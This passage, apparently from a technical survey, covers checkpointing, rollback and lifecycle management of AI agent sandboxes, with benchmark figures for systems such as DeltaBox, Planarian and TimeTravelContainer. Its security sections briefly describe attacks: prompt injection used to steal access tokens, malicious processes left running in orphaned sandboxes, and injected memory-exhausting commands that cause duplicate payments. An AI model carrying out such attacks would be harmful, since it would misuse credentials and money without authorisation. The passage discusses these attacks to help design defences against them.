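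The researchers had predicted 16 failures from the files, and 14 occurred. The seven obligations that they expected to hold and could test conclusively all held. Both wrong predictions concerned one system, whose ready-made image included database safeguards that its repository didn't show. One of these predictions was among only four tests of state loss after a replacement, so the 41.5% figure could be somewhat too high. The researchers chose the 12 systems to cover as many obligations as possible, and tested each obligation on one to five systems. The results confirm that the failures are real but provide little evidence of how common they are.

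The 10-second limit interrupted a run on both systems that ran LangGraph's production server. Both later completed the run but repeated the interrupted step. A research agent without a recovery mechanism repeated every model call from the start when the researchers sent its request again.

The researchers also searched project histories for evidence that developers run into these problems. From 39,261 code changes and problem reports, they identified 122 repairs in 63 repositories. Of these, 111 addressed one of the 14 obligations, and together they covered 12 of them. A deployment event had caused each failure, but developers changed only application code in 95 of the 122 repairs.

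About a third of the repairs were incomplete. Of 13 repairs meant to let running work finish, 11 added code to do so but kept the 10-second limit, so Docker would still end any longer run. Eight of the 23 repairs for interrupted runs reported the interruption but didn't resume the work.

### Separating the session record, the harness and the sandbox

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design that can tolerate the loss of any single container. At first, the service ran the harness, the agent's commands and the session record in one container, so the session was lost if that container failed. Harness bugs, network faults and container failures all looked the same from outside. To find the cause, an engineer had to open a shell inside the container, which often held the user's data.

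Anthropic then separated the session, the harness and the sandbox. The session is now an append-only log stored outside the other two. If the sandbox fails, the harness reports this to the model as a failed tool call. If the model retries, the service creates a new container from a standard recipe. If the harness fails, a new one reads the log and continues from the last recorded event. Unlike in the original OpenHands, the harness and sandbox don't keep separate records of the conversation that could diverge.

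The log can't restore the old container's files, so a new container doesn't have them unless something saved them elsewhere. Like OpenHands' log, Anthropic's doesn't show whether an interrupted tool call took effect.

With the harness outside the container, the model can start responding before the container is ready. Anthropic measured a drop of roughly 60% in the median time to the first part of a response, and a larger drop for the slowest 5% of sessions. Its post gives no failure rates before and after the change, so it doesn't show whether separation made the service more reliable. OpenHands' error rate fell after its developers did the opposite and moved the harness into the container. In Anthropic's design, however, a session can continue after a call to the sandbox fails.

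Separation also made credentials safer. In the old design, code written by the model ran in the same container as the service's access tokens. An attacker who obtained the tokens through prompt injection could start new sessions without the original restrictions. Managed Agents now keeps the tokens for MCP tools in a vault behind a credential proxy.

Customers can also run the sandbox on their own machines. According to Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, a session then waits in a queue until a worker process on the customer's machine claims it. If no worker is connected, the session keeps waiting instead of failing, so the retailer would have to monitor the queue to notice the problem. Anthropic also tells customers to keep their main API key off the worker's machine, because the agent's tool calls could read it.

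### When lifecycle failures become security failures

Removing a container deletes its copy of a password, but the password may still be valid. In Managed Agents, deleting a session deletes its log and sandbox but not the credential vault, because the vault is a separate resource. The retailer would have to revoke the billing agent's mail password separately when the task ended.

The server in Agent Sandbox's example reads its secrets only when its container starts, so if the operator replaces a key, the server keeps using the old one until someone restarts the container. If an attacker has taken over a container with such a key, the operator has to cancel the key with the service that issued it. A credential proxy makes this easier because the operator can withdraw the agent's access without changing the container.

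A container's identity can also outlast its task. In kagent's newer design, different agents use the same pod at different times. CNCF asks, without answering, whether access rules should therefore belong to the agent. If a gateway identified the billing agent only by its pod, the next agent on that pod could inherit its access to customer records. The gateway should check an identity that the platform issues for each session and cancels when the session ends. LangGraph systems can mix up their users in a similar way. Mastouri and colleagues found that 6% of the 433 systems used one fixed conversation for every request, so all of a system's users shared it.

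An orphaned sandbox keeps running after the program that managed it has stopped. It costs money, and it keeps its mounts, network access and perhaps its credentials. A background process that an attacker had planted in the billing agent's sandbox could keep copying files after everyone thought the task was over. A killed program never runs its shutdown code, so the 14 systems in the study that did not ensure the release of their external resources could leave such orphans.

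The safest remedy is an expiry time that the provider enforces, like the timer in Agent Sandbox. The harness can also search for leftover resources each time it starts, as developers did in five of the study's repositories. This works only if the harness starts again, and the harness should check that no other session is using a resource before deleting it.

Repeated actions are a security problem when they exceed what someone authorised. If a manager approves one refund and a restart causes the agent to send two, the second has no approval. The usual defence is an idempotency key, a unique identifier that the harness saves before the action and sends with every attempt. The payment service then ignores repeats with the same key. Without this protection, an attacker could cause repeats, for example by injecting a command that uses up the container's memory just after a payment. Restoring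 an older checkpoint can repeat actions from much further back.

The right way to stop a container depends on the reason for stopping it. Before a routine update, the bridge should refuse new calls, let running ones finish, save the agent's state, and then revoke credentials and remove the container. If the retailer suspects that someone has hijacked the agent, the bridge should revoke the credentials first and kill the container immediately, even though this leaves the current batch half converted. Following the routine order would give the attacker up to 180 more seconds, or up to an hour with LangChain's longest setting.

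## Saving and restoring an agent's working state

If the retailer kills the billing agent's container halfway through a batch, it can recover only the state it saved beforehand. A checkpoint is a saved copy of selected state from which the agent can later continue. The state a checkpoint restores is its recovery boundary. Anything outside the boundary keeps its current value, or the harness has to rebuild it.

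In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems that save and restore agents. They describe an agent system as a set of components, such as the conversation record, the files and each running tool. A checkpoint covers some of these. After a rollback, the covered components return to their saved state, the others keep their current state or start again, and the outside world stays as it is. If the retailer restores the repository's files on Thursday from a checkpoint made on Tuesday, the agent has Tuesday's files, Thursday's conversation and Thursday's customer database, a combination that never existed before.

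### Three recovery boundaries

Wu and colleagues group the systems by the main kind of state they restore. The framework LangGraph restores its own records, the coding assistant Cline restores project files, and the hosted sandbox service E2B restores a whole running system.

| | Framework state | Workspace state | Operating-system state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | LangGraph | Cline | E2B |
| Contents | Messages, intermediate results and pending steps | Project files | Files, memory and running processes in the sandbox |
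| Time of saving | After each step | After file edits and terminal commands | When the developer's program requests it |
| Restoration | Load a checkpoint and run the later steps again | Return to a point in the task's history | Start a new sandbox from the snapshot |
| What it misses | Files and running programs | Memory, running programs, system software and files outside the project | Remote services and any harness outside the sandbox |

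LangGraph represents a task as a graph of steps, some of which can run in parallel. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, each checkpoint lists the steps due next and points to the previous checkpoint. If one parallel step fails, LangGraph keeps the results of the others so they don't have to run again. If a developer returns to an earlier checkpoint, LangGraph repeats everything after it, including model calls and requests to outside services.

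The developer also chooses when LangGraph writes to storage. It can write each checkpoint before the next step starts or during that step, which is faster but could lose the checkpoint in a crash. The fastest setting writes only when the run ends or pauses for a person, so a crash mid-run loses all the intermediate state. OpenHands' event log also preserves framework state, but records each event separately.

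Cline keeps its checkpoints in a separate "shadow" Git repository and includes files that the project's own repository doesn't track. The user can restore the files, the task's history or both. If the user restores only the files, the agent's history still records edits that no longer exist. If the user restores only the history, the files may contain edits that the agent has no record of making. If the billing application's test server is running when Cline restores older code, the server may keep running the newer code it has already loaded into memory.

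Hermes, a general-purpose agent that Wu and colleagues also studied, saves the workspace before a risky action. It treats only file-writing tools and certain destructive commands as risky, so it could miss damage from other commands. It also skips files larger than 10 MB, which might include an export of the customer records.

E2B briefly pauses a sandbox to take a snapshot. E2B's *Sandbox snapshots* warns that this drops all active connections, so the harness has to reconnect. A developer can start many new sandboxes from one snapshot, or suspend a single sandbox and resume it later. Suspending takes about four seconds per GiB of memory and resuming takes about one second, according to E2B's *Sandbox persistence*. The developer can also save only the files, which is lighter, but the sandbox then reboots when it resumes and loses its running programs (E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots*).

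Saving the files alone is enough for some agents. *TenonAgent* (2026), a paper on freeing the memory of idle sandboxes, lists four conditions:

- The harness keeps the conversation and the task's progress outside the sandbox.
- Each action runs as a new process and doesn't depend on a program, connection or shell session left by an earlier one.
- Everything that later actions need is in designated directories, and the rest can come from the original image.
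- The last action and all the processes it started have ended, and the harness has recorded the result.

The billing agent meets these conditions while it edits code with separate shell commands. It stops meeting them once it starts a test server that later commands need, so TenonAgent would then keep the sandbox in memory.

### How a full checkpoint works

Checkpointing a running program requires its memory as well as its files. CRIU, an open-source tool, saves Linux processes by writing their memory to disk along with details such as their process numbers, threads and open files. Guo and colleagues' Planarian, which undoes agents' actions, uses CRIU for containers as follows:

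1. Planarian waits for running tool calls to finish, blocks new ones and freezes every process in the container.
2. CRIU saves the processes, which stay frozen afterwards.
3. The file system takes a snapshot.
4. Planarian records the memory copy and the file snapshot together as one checkpoint. If either part failed, it doesn't treat the checkpoint as valid.
5. Planarian unfreezes the processes and accepts tool calls again.

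To restore the checkpoint, Planarian stops the container, puts the files back and then uses CRIU to rebuild the processes. The files must be in place first because CRIU reopens them by path. The processes then continue from where Planarian froze them.

If the system saves memory and files at different moments, the two copies may be inconsistent. Suppose the billing agent runs a script that checks addresses in batches, adds the results to a file and keeps the number of the next batch in memory. The system saves the script's memory just before batch 12, and the script finishes the batch before the system saves the files. The restored script then checks batch 12 again and adds its results a second time. If the system instead saves the files before batch 12 and the memory after it, the restored script starts at batch 13 and the results of batch 12 are missing. Each copy is accurate by itself,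 so checking them separately would not reveal the error.

### Saving only the changes

Saving all of a container's memory and files takes time, even though most of that data hasn't changed since the previous checkpoint. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured agents repairing software and found that an average step changed 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of its files.

An incremental checkpoint saves only what has changed since the previous checkpoint. Linux divides memory into blocks called pages, usually 4 KiB each, and can mark each page that a program writes to. CRIU clears the marks at one checkpoint and saves only the newly marked pages at the next. Restoring requires the last full copy and every incremental copy since. A long chain of incremental copies slows restoration, so DeltaBox merges older copies in the background and Planarian makes a new full copy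 at regular intervals.

CRIU normally has to make a full copy after every restore, because Linux marks all the memory pages of a rebuilt process as changed. CRIU also refuses to build on an earlier checkpoint if the process started after that checkpoint was made, since Linux may have reused an old process number for a different program. Planarian tracks which checkpoint the process came from. It clears the marks before the process continues and adjusts the checkpoint's recorded time, so CRIU can make another incremental copy. In Guo and colleagues' test with 8 GB of memory, this made the first checkpoint after a rollback 11 times faster than CRIU's usual incremental mode.

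File layers avoid copying unchanged files. An overlay file system keeps changes in a separate writable layer. It copies a file to that layer before a program changes it, a method called copy-on-write. To make a checkpoint, the system makes the writable layer read-only and adds an empty one above it. To restore the checkpoint, it discards the layers added since. Some file systems copy only the changed blocks, which saves more space when an agent edits one line of a large file.

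Linux's fork operation applies copy-on-write to memory. It creates a second process that shares all its pages with the first, and Linux makes a private copy of a page only when one of the processes writes to it. A checkpointing system can keep the second process frozen and fork it again whenever it needs to restore that state. However, fork copies only the thread that called it. In a program with several threads, the copy may wait forever for a lock that a missing thread held. The frozen process also takes up memory and disappears if the machine restarts.

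Forking a whole sandbox lets two copies of an agent try different solutions from the same starting point, but the second copy should not necessarily inherit everything. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime that controls agents through explicit permissions. When it forks an agent, the runtime discards the model's pending actions in the new copy, rechecks permissions, and removes any that are revoked, expired or limited-use. Otherwise, two agents might each use an approval meant for one action.

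### DeltaBox: fast rollback for searching agents

Dong and colleagues designed DeltaBox for agents that search through alternatives. The search program has the agent try a code change, tests it, and returns to a promising earlier state to try something else. Each return requires restoring that state, so slow restoration slows the whole search.

DeltaBox runs inside a Firecracker microVM but saves only the agent's processes and files. When the agent's process finishes an action, it forks a frozen copy of itself, called a template. DeltaBox's file system, DeltaFS, then makes the current writable layer read-only and adds a new writable layer. Linux's standard overlay file system can't change its layers while programs have files open, so Dong and colleagues extended it. In the background, the checkpointing tool CRIU makes an incremental copy of the template. This work overlaps with the wait for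 the model's reply, and a separate process keeps the connection to the model open.

To restore a state, DeltaBox kills the current process, switches to the matching file layers and forks the template. The new process resumes from the point just after the checkpoint, and its memory contains nothing from later events. If DeltaBox has deleted the template to save space, CRIU rebuilds the process from disk and loads its memory pages as needed. DeltaBox also uses CRIU if other threads or child processes are still running at the checkpoint, because fork would lose them.

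Dong and colleagues tested DeltaBox on repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in projects ranging from the large web framework Django to small command-line tools. They replayed searches that used the model Qwen3-Coder-30B, with an average of 26.4 checkpoints and 27.8 restorations per search. They compared DeltaBox with E2B (run on their own server), CubeSandbox (an open-source microVM sandbox) and three combinations of existing tools.

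| System | Average checkpoint | Average restoration |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox, from a template | 10.83 ms, during the model's reply | 1.86 ms |
| DeltaBox, from disk | same | 9.29 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| CRIU with file copies | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| Firecracker memory and disk snapshots | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
| File copies and replayed actions | 313 ms, once per search | 14.2 s |

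The slowest method takes 14.2 seconds to restore a copy of the files and repeat the agent's earlier commands to rebuild its memory. Copying the files takes 4% of that time, restarting the agent and reloading its indexes takes 45%, and repeating the commands takes 51%. E2B spends 61% of its restoration time waiting for the agent to respond after the virtual machine resumes. DeltaBox avoids this wait because its virtual machine keeps running.

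When both systems save checkpoints during the model's reply, CRIU with file copies delays the agent by an average of 91 milliseconds and DeltaBox causes no delay, which is a smaller gap than the table suggests. CRIU with file copies still takes more than 300 times as long as DeltaBox to restore a state.

Dong and colleagues also replayed 12 complete searches on three of the systems. DeltaBox added 1–2% to the time taken by the model and the agent's actions, while E2B added 64–86% and CubeSandbox 74–104%. The billing agent would gain much less from DeltaBox, because it might roll back only once or twice in five days.

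The comparison with E2B and CubeSandbox is somewhat uneven because they normally give each branch of the search its own virtual machine, while DeltaBox runs many branches in one. Each branch has its own processes and writable files, but they share the guest's kernel. DeltaBox therefore restores less state, and a bug in that kernel could let one branch interfere with the others. The paper's 61 correctness checks all passed, but they tested DeltaFS and not whether the restored memory matched the files.

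Templates also use a lot of memory. With no limit on their number, memory use grew 4.7 times within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can cap the number of templates and discard states that the search can no longer reach. It can also skip the checkpoint after a command that only reads files, and repeat the command if it later needs that state. In one measurement, 77% of the checkpoints followed read-only commands. Dong and colleagues left skipping off in the speed tests because it makes restoration slower.

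In reinforcement learning, many copies of an agent attempt the same task, so each needs its own sandbox with the same starting state. DeltaBox forked up to 64 sandboxes from one template in 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each. It was 10 to 25 times faster than E2B and CubeSandbox in a test that also checked that each new sandbox had inherited the template's memory.

### Planarian and changes in remote services

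DeltaBox does not undo changes outside the sandbox, such as the billing agent's conversion of customer records. Guo and colleagues designed Planarian to reverse some of these changes too. Its checkpoints, called statepoints, cover the container's files and processes as well as changes the agent has made through supported MCP tools.

Because Planarian cannot take a snapshot of a database that belongs to another service, a proxy between the agent and the database's MCP server records how to undo each change. For example, when the agent updates some addresses, the proxy adds to the request one operation that saves the old contents of the affected rows and another that records which rows the update changed. The database runs these operations and the update as a single transaction, so it cannot make the change without also saving the information needed to reverse it.

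A statepoint records the agent's position in the sequence of MCP calls. To roll back, Planarian stops the container and reverses all database changes made after that point, starting with the most recent. If the agent changed an address from A to B and then to C, this order restores B and then A. The opposite order would leave the address at B. Planarian then restores the container's files and processes.

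This method works only if nobody else changes the same data. If a customer corrects an address on the retailer's website after the agent has converted it, a rollback could replace the correction with the old address. Guo and colleagues state this assumption, which is reasonable for a private test database but probably not for the retailer's live records.

Planarian's prototype can reverse only database commands, and its proxy rejects any request it cannot make reversible. A mail tool behind such a proxy could not send messages, because there is no reliable way to withdraw them once sent. The retailer could connect the mail tool directly, but then a rollback would not cover mail.

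Forking has a similar limit. Two copies of the agent can have separate files and processes but would still change the same customer records. Planarian therefore blocks the new copy from using a service that can reverse changes but cannot branch its data. Some databases, such as Neon and Dolt, can create independent branches, and Planarian can connect each copy of the agent to its own branch.

After a rollback, Planarian leaves the conversation intact and adds a description of the restored state and the outcome of earlier attempts, so the agent can avoid repeating its mistakes. The user, the harness or the agent can choose a statepoint. Guo and colleagues let an agent use rollback in three games, and its score in Mario was 15 times that of an agent with no saved states. Rollback doesn't explain all of the difference, because snapshots also affect the timing of the game. An agent whose game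 Planarian saved but never rolled back also outscored the agent without snapshots.

To measure the added time, Guo and colleagues replayed recorded tool calls and took a snapshot after each one. On nine system-administration tasks, Planarian added about 1%, while Podman, a container engine, added 20% when making full copies. On 16 software-building tasks, Planarian added under 3% and Podman added 59%. On 50 database tasks, Planarian added 3%, including the time to roll back the container and the database. Calls to the database's MCP server took 1.3 times as long, but they were short compared with the model's replies.

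### TimeTravelContainer and tools with large memory

Some professional tools take minutes to load their data and then hold many gigabytes in memory. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from NVIDIA that forks a container while such a tool is running. The system builds on gVisor, whose Sentry already handles processes, files and network connections in an ordinary program. It can therefore copy the whole environment, including all the threads that Linux's fork would not copy. It does not need root access, hardware virtualisation or changes to the host's kernel.

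The new container shares memory pages and files with the original until one of them makes a change. TimeTravelContainer can pause an idle copy but keep it in memory, which frees the processor and lets the copy resume immediately. It can also "dehydrate" a copy by writing the copy's private pages to disk and freeing the memory. When the copy resumes, it loads each page as needed. The system can also start a copy on another machine, which fetches pages from the first machine or shared storage.

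NVIDIA's researchers tested cloning with Innovus, a program for laying out computer chips. For one chip design, saving a session, starting a second copy of Innovus and loading the session took 86.5 seconds. Forking took 1.03 seconds, which is about 84 times faster. For a larger design, the times were 185.7 and 3.01 seconds. These measurements exclude the model and the rest of the agent's work. Wiring the chip still takes most of the time in the full layout process, so faster cloning alone would speed up the whole job by much less.

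The memory savings depend on how much the copies diverge. Six separate sessions with the smaller design used 25.1 GB, while six forked sessions used 7.5 GB. After the copies had run checks and made edits, forking still saved 56%. The paper's summary gives a range of 31–72%, but its detailed results include a 24% saving for two edited copies of the larger design.

A second test used KLayout, which checks chip layouts for errors. Over ten calls, TimeTravelContainer was 1.7 to 2.1 times faster on small designs and 8.0 to 9.7 times faster on large ones. For the largest design, the time fell from 23.7 hours to 2.5 hours. The paper also reports speedups of up to 173 times for single calls, but these exclude the initial preparation. On the large designs, preparation appears to take about as long as one ordinary call, based on the ten-call figures, so forking saves time only if the agent makes several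 calls.

The paper states that E2B's snapshots omit live memory. E2B's documentation contradicts this, as does the DeltaBox comparison, which used E2B's memory snapshots.

### What each system trusts and cannot restore

| System | Trusted components | State it cannot restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | Guest kernel with DeltaFS, CRIU, and the programs that coordinate checkpoints | Guest kernel, files outside the task's repository, remote services |
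| Planarian | Host kernel, Podman, CRIU, the ZFS file system, and the proxy's reversal rules | Remote changes that it cannot reverse, and changes by other users |
| TimeTravelContainer | Its extended version of gVisor and the host kernel | Remote services |

DeltaBox keeps its checkpoints inside the microVM, so a command that took over the guest kernel could alter the saved states of every branch of the search. Planarian stores its checkpoints outside the container, but a command that exploited the shared host kernel could still alter them. TimeTravelContainer has gVisor's extra barrier between the container and the host kernel, but all copies of a container depend on one shared process and one pool of memory pages, so a fault in either could affect every copy.

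DeltaBox and Planarian also write process memory to disk at each checkpoint. TimeTravelContainer's dehydrated copies save only their private pages and depend on the shared pool for the rest. A copy left idle for days may therefore be useless if the host restarts, even though part of it is on disk. The retailer would still need a separate backup of any files it wanted to keep.

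## What persistent state does for long tasks and resource use

Saving the billing agent's state takes time and storage, and keeping its container running takes memory. The retailer benefits from either only if the agent would otherwise have to repeat work.

### What the agent would have to redo

Installed packages are the simplest case. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemistry task in which a model had to predict the properties of molecules from their names. The model's container had only Python and some scientific libraries. The first package the model installed didn't work because of a version conflict, so it installed Java and then a program that converts chemical names into structures. The conversion succeeded at the eighteenth step. Replacing the container just before that step would have forced the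 model to install everything again.

A search index can take longer to prepare than a package. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) measured agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia passages. The agents' search tool kept an index of up to 98 GB in memory. If the tool stopped after each question, it would have to load the index again for the next one.

Partial results include the billing agent's unfinished code and its list of faulty addresses. The technical report *Apodex 1.1* (Apodex, 2026) describes a runtime that keeps an agent's files, search results, program outputs and reports from helper agents in one persistent workspace. If an input changes, the system should discard only the results that depend on it. For example, if the accounts department corrected a postcode rule on the fourth day, the billing agent would have to recheck the addresses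 it affects but could keep its other work.

Apodex writes each step as W(t+1) = T(W(t), a(t)), where W(t) is the workspace, a(t) is the agent's action and T is the action's effect. The model receives only an observation of the result, such as the last lines of a program's output. A conversation record contains these observations, so it usually isn't enough to rebuild the workspace. Repeating the actions may not rebuild it either, because T can involve chance or depend on tool versions.

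Notes are useful because a model's context is limited and long contexts take up memory on the processors that run the model. Park, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents different amounts of context in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems with the Aries Experimentation Framework*. On research tasks, one agent's success rate peaked at 95% with 160,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the point where its conversations stopped overflowing the context. On software and terminal tasks, small or medium contexts worked best. Park and colleagues calculate that 25 GB of processor memory could hold 176 ordinary requests at once but only 40 typical agent requests. If the billing agent keeps its batch list in a file, it can load the list into its context only when necessary.

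### The LLM-in-Sandbox experiments

Cheng and colleagues tested whether access to a computer helps models with tasks other than programming. Their system, LLM-in-Sandbox, gives a model a Docker container with internet access, a shell, a file editor and a command for ending the task. Files, shell variables and the working directory persist between commands. Seven models attempted problems in six fields, with and without the container. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, when the models had the container.

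| Field | Range for the six stronger models | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +4.2 to +15.5 | −13.5 |
| Physics | +1.7 to +7.6 | +2.7 |
| Chemistry | +0.5 to +14.4 | −7.1 |
| Biomedicine | −6.8 to +3.8 | −0.8 |
| Questions about long documents | −0.7 to +6.2 | +1.9 |
| Following precise instructions | −11.7 to +14.4 | −4.7 |

The stronger models improved in 32 of 36 comparisons. The largest gain was in mathematics, where Qwen3-Coder rose from 26.0% to 41.5%, and the largest loss was in following instructions, where MiniMax-M2 fell from 73.0% to 61.3%. A container is of little use to a model that hasn't learned to work with it. Qwen3-4B, a small model, did worse in four of the six fields. It took an average of 23.7 steps per task, compared with 12.6 for the others, but rarely used files, calculations or outside resources. After Cheng and colleagues trained it in the container on general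 reading tasks, its average fell to 7.0 steps and its mathematics score with the container rose from 32.5% to 53.3%.

All the tasks in these six fields used one image of about 1.1 GB. SWE-Gym, a collection of software-repair tasks with a separate image for each task, takes up to 6 TB. The comparison is uneven, because repairing software often requires particular versions of many libraries. Cheng and colleagues also used an environment prepared for the benchmark when they tested their models on software repair. A general image saves storage but adds running time, since the agent has to install the software it needs in each new container. Over a five-day task in a persistent container, it would have to install that software only once.

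### Separating persistence from tool access

None of Cheng and colleagues' experiments separates the effect of persistence from that of tool access. The container gave the models a shell, internet access, files and repeated attempts at once. The gains in mathematics, for example, could come entirely from running calculations.

One experiment came closer by giving the models the same tools but changing where they found about 100,000 tokens of documents. The average score was 35.6% with the documents in the prompt and 49.6% with them in files, though three of the seven models did worse with files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 11.9% to 61.8%, but it had scored 60.5% with the documents in its prompt and no container. The 11.9% may be due to the experiment's limit of 131,072 tokens for the whole conversation, since the documents would have left little room for tool calls. The experiment supports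 keeping bulky material out of the context, but it doesn't test whether an agent benefits from keeping its own work, because the researchers supplied the files before the agent started.

Files also reduced token use on the long-document questions, from 88,000–103,000 tokens per question to 13,000–25,000 for the four models that Cheng and colleagues measured. On most other tasks, the container increased token use because the models took more steps.

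Apodex compares a single agent with a team of agents. The team also uses more computation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of persistent state. A direct test would give the same model the same tools for a long task and erase its files and notes between sessions in a random half of the runs.

### The cost of restarting from zero

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much persistence could save. Suppose a task has n steps, each attempt at a step succeeds with probability q, and a failure destroys all unsaved work. Let E(n) be the expected number of attempts needed to finish. The agent has to complete n − 1 steps and then attempt one more, after which it has a probability of 1 − q of starting again from zero:

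```
E(n) = E(n−1) + 1 + (1 − q) × E(n)
E(n) = (E(n−1) + 1) / q
     = (q^−n − 1) / (1 − q),   starting from E(0) = 0
```

If the agent saves after every step, a failure costs only the current step. Each step then takes 1/q attempts on average, and the whole task takes n/q. If it saves after every k steps, it completes n/k shorter tasks, each of which takes E(k) attempts. With q = 0.99, the results are:

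| Saving | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Never | about 173 attempts | about 15,100 attempts |
| Every 10 steps | about 106 | about 529 |
| Every step | about 101 | about 505 |

These figures leave out the time taken to save checkpoints. In the 100-step task, saving after every step avoids about 72 attempts but requires 100 saves, so it is worthwhile only if a save takes less than about 0.7 times as long as a step. In the 500-step task, it would be worthwhile even if each save took 29 times as long as a step. Saving every ten steps gives nearly the same benefit with a tenth of the saves.

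The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, equally likely at every step and noticed immediately. These assumptions are more realistic for machine crashes than for an agent's own mistakes. If the billing agent misunderstands an address format, it will probably fail the same way when it retries, and a checkpoint made before anyone notices will preserve the mistake.

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence that failures cluster. The study measured 144 software-repair runs of Claude Code with two models. In 85% of the runs with one model and 97% with the other, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row. Some of this may be sensible testing after each edit. Restarting can also lead an agent to a different solution. In three runs of one task, the agent solved it differently each time and took between 222 and 402 seconds.

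### Keeping, pausing or rebuilding a sandbox

While an agent waits, the platform can keep its sandbox in memory, pause it, or delete it and rebuild it later. Multiplying the sandbox's memory by the time it occupies that memory gives a rough comparison of these options. For memory M and an idle gap g, keeping the sandbox uses M × g. Pausing it uses about M × (c + r), where c is the time to save it and r the time to restore it. Pausing also requires storage for the saved copy and delays the resumed work by r. Rebuilding uses at most M × b, where b is the rebuilding time, and loses anything that the rebuild can't reproduce.

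Suppose a sandbox uses 2 GB and sits idle for 60 seconds. Keeping it running would use 120 GB-seconds. At E2B's documented speeds, saving it would take about 8 seconds and restoring it about 1 second, so pausing would use about 18 GB-seconds. Rebuilding it would use up to 240 GB-seconds if that took two minutes. The table compares this 60-second wait with a short wait for a model's reply and an overnight wait for a colleague.

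| Gap | Keep | Pause | Rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds | 5.4 GB-seconds | 18 | up to 240 |
| 60 seconds | 120 | 18 | up to 240 |
| 12 hours | 86,400 | 18 | up to 240 |

At these speeds, pausing a sandbox uses less memory-time than keeping it in memory only if the wait is longer than 9 seconds. Sreenivasa (2026), in *Held While Waiting*, measured how long customer-service agents waited for replies from a model. The median wait was about 2.7 seconds, and 90% were between 1.7 and 6.5 seconds. Pausing would have used more memory-time during almost all of them. In a median wait, the platform would still be saving the sandbox when the reply arrived.

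Waits for people are much longer. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 35,037 production sessions of coding agents and found idle periods from seconds to overnight. It recommends that the harness report when an agent is waiting and, if possible, what will end the wait. The billing agent's harness could then keep the sandbox running during a model call and pause it while waiting for the accounts department to answer a question.

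Depending on the provider's prices, suspending a sandbox between tool calls can cost more than keeping it running. Park and colleagues replayed recorded tool calls under the prices of Amazon's Lambda MicroVMs, which charge for saving and restoring a sandbox as well as for running it. Suspending the sandbox after every call cut the running cost by 65%, but the save and restore charges brought the total to 4.9 times the cost of keeping it running. Waiting longer before suspending the sandbox avoids some of these charges. Sreenivasa points out that suspended MicroVMs still count towards Amazon's memory quota, so suspension doesn't free all of a customer's capacity.

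Faster methods have drawbacks too. DeltaBox, for example, keeps its frozen copies in memory. *SpecBox* (2026) reduces the delay by predicting which sandbox an agent will need and starting it while the model is still writing its reply. A wrong guess would waste memory.

### Measured memory use

The 2 GB in the example could be the memory the sandbox actually uses or the amount the platform reserves for it, which can differ widely. Zheng and colleagues found that a Claude Code container used about 185 MB for most of a task. Tests and package installations raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB, and some peaks reached 4 GB. In the most extreme task, the peak was 15.4 times the average, and memory use returned to normal within seconds. If a waiting container uses only 185 MB, it uses about 11 GB-seconds of memory over 60 seconds, but a platform that keeps 2 GB available for the next burst reserves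 120 GB-seconds.

| Container | Typical memory | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and its tools (Zheng and colleagues) | 185 MB when quiet | up to 4 GB |
| Coding tools only (Choi and colleagues) | 2–73 MB on average | 9–156 MB |
| LLM-in-Sandbox (Cheng and colleagues) | 50 MB when idle | 200 MB |
| Shared web-search tools (Choi and colleagues) | 13 GB on average | 13 GB |
| Shared search index (Choi and colleagues) | up to 98 GB on average | 99 GB |

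The coding figures differ partly because Zheng and colleagues ran the harness in the same container as the tools, while Choi and colleagues ran it elsewhere. The tasks also differ. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, commands for a medical-imaging project needed about 4 GB, while those for a video-streaming tool needed only 291 MB.

These bursts make it hard to choose a memory limit. A limit set at the peak leaves over 90% of the memory unused most of the time, and one set at the average causes the kernel to kill programs during ordinary tests. Zheng and colleagues argue that killing an agent's container destroys its conversation, which can't be saved or moved. That was because the harness ran inside the container. A session log kept outside the container, as in Anthropic's Managed Agents, would survive.

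Persistence can also increase memory use. When agents repeated their tests, some memory from earlier attempts remained in use, up to 502 MB. Restarting only the leftover programs would release it without losing the files.

Start-up time is one reason to keep containers longer. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, preparing the container and starting the agent took 31–48% of the total time, excluding image downloads. Most of the delay came from changing file ownership for user mapping, which takes longer with larger images; the images tested averaged 3.5 GB. The tests covered only one agent and one benchmark, so delays could be much shorter with other agents and images.

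### ToolSched and agents on a shared host

Bursts cause fewer failures if they don't all happen at once. *ToolSched* (Zou, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents an MCP server that runs shell commands for several agents on one computer, with a separate container for each task. With every command, the agent estimates how much memory, processor time and disk traffic the command will need. It also states whether the command is safe to repeat and how to restart any background programs.

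ToolSched holds each command until enough memory is available. It is less strict about the processor and disk, because a shortage there only slows commands down. A delayed command looks like a slow one to the agent. ToolSched also uses the results of earlier commands to correct new estimates, which reduced the average error in its memory estimates from 420 MB to 43 MB.

If memory still runs out, ToolSched stops a command that has greatly exceeded its estimate, favouring one that started recently, and puts it back in the queue. It saves the container's files before every command, which took 54 milliseconds on average, and restores them if the stopped command isn't safe to repeat. This recovery was necessary for 9 of 1,946 commands. When it reruns a command for the billing agent, ToolSched could still convert part of a batch in the customer database twice without notifying the agent.

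Zou and colleagues tested it on a computer with 4 GB of memory, using 75 terminal tasks that their model could complete within the time limit.

| Method | Tasks completed | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Run all tasks at once | 64 of 75 | 3,392 seconds |
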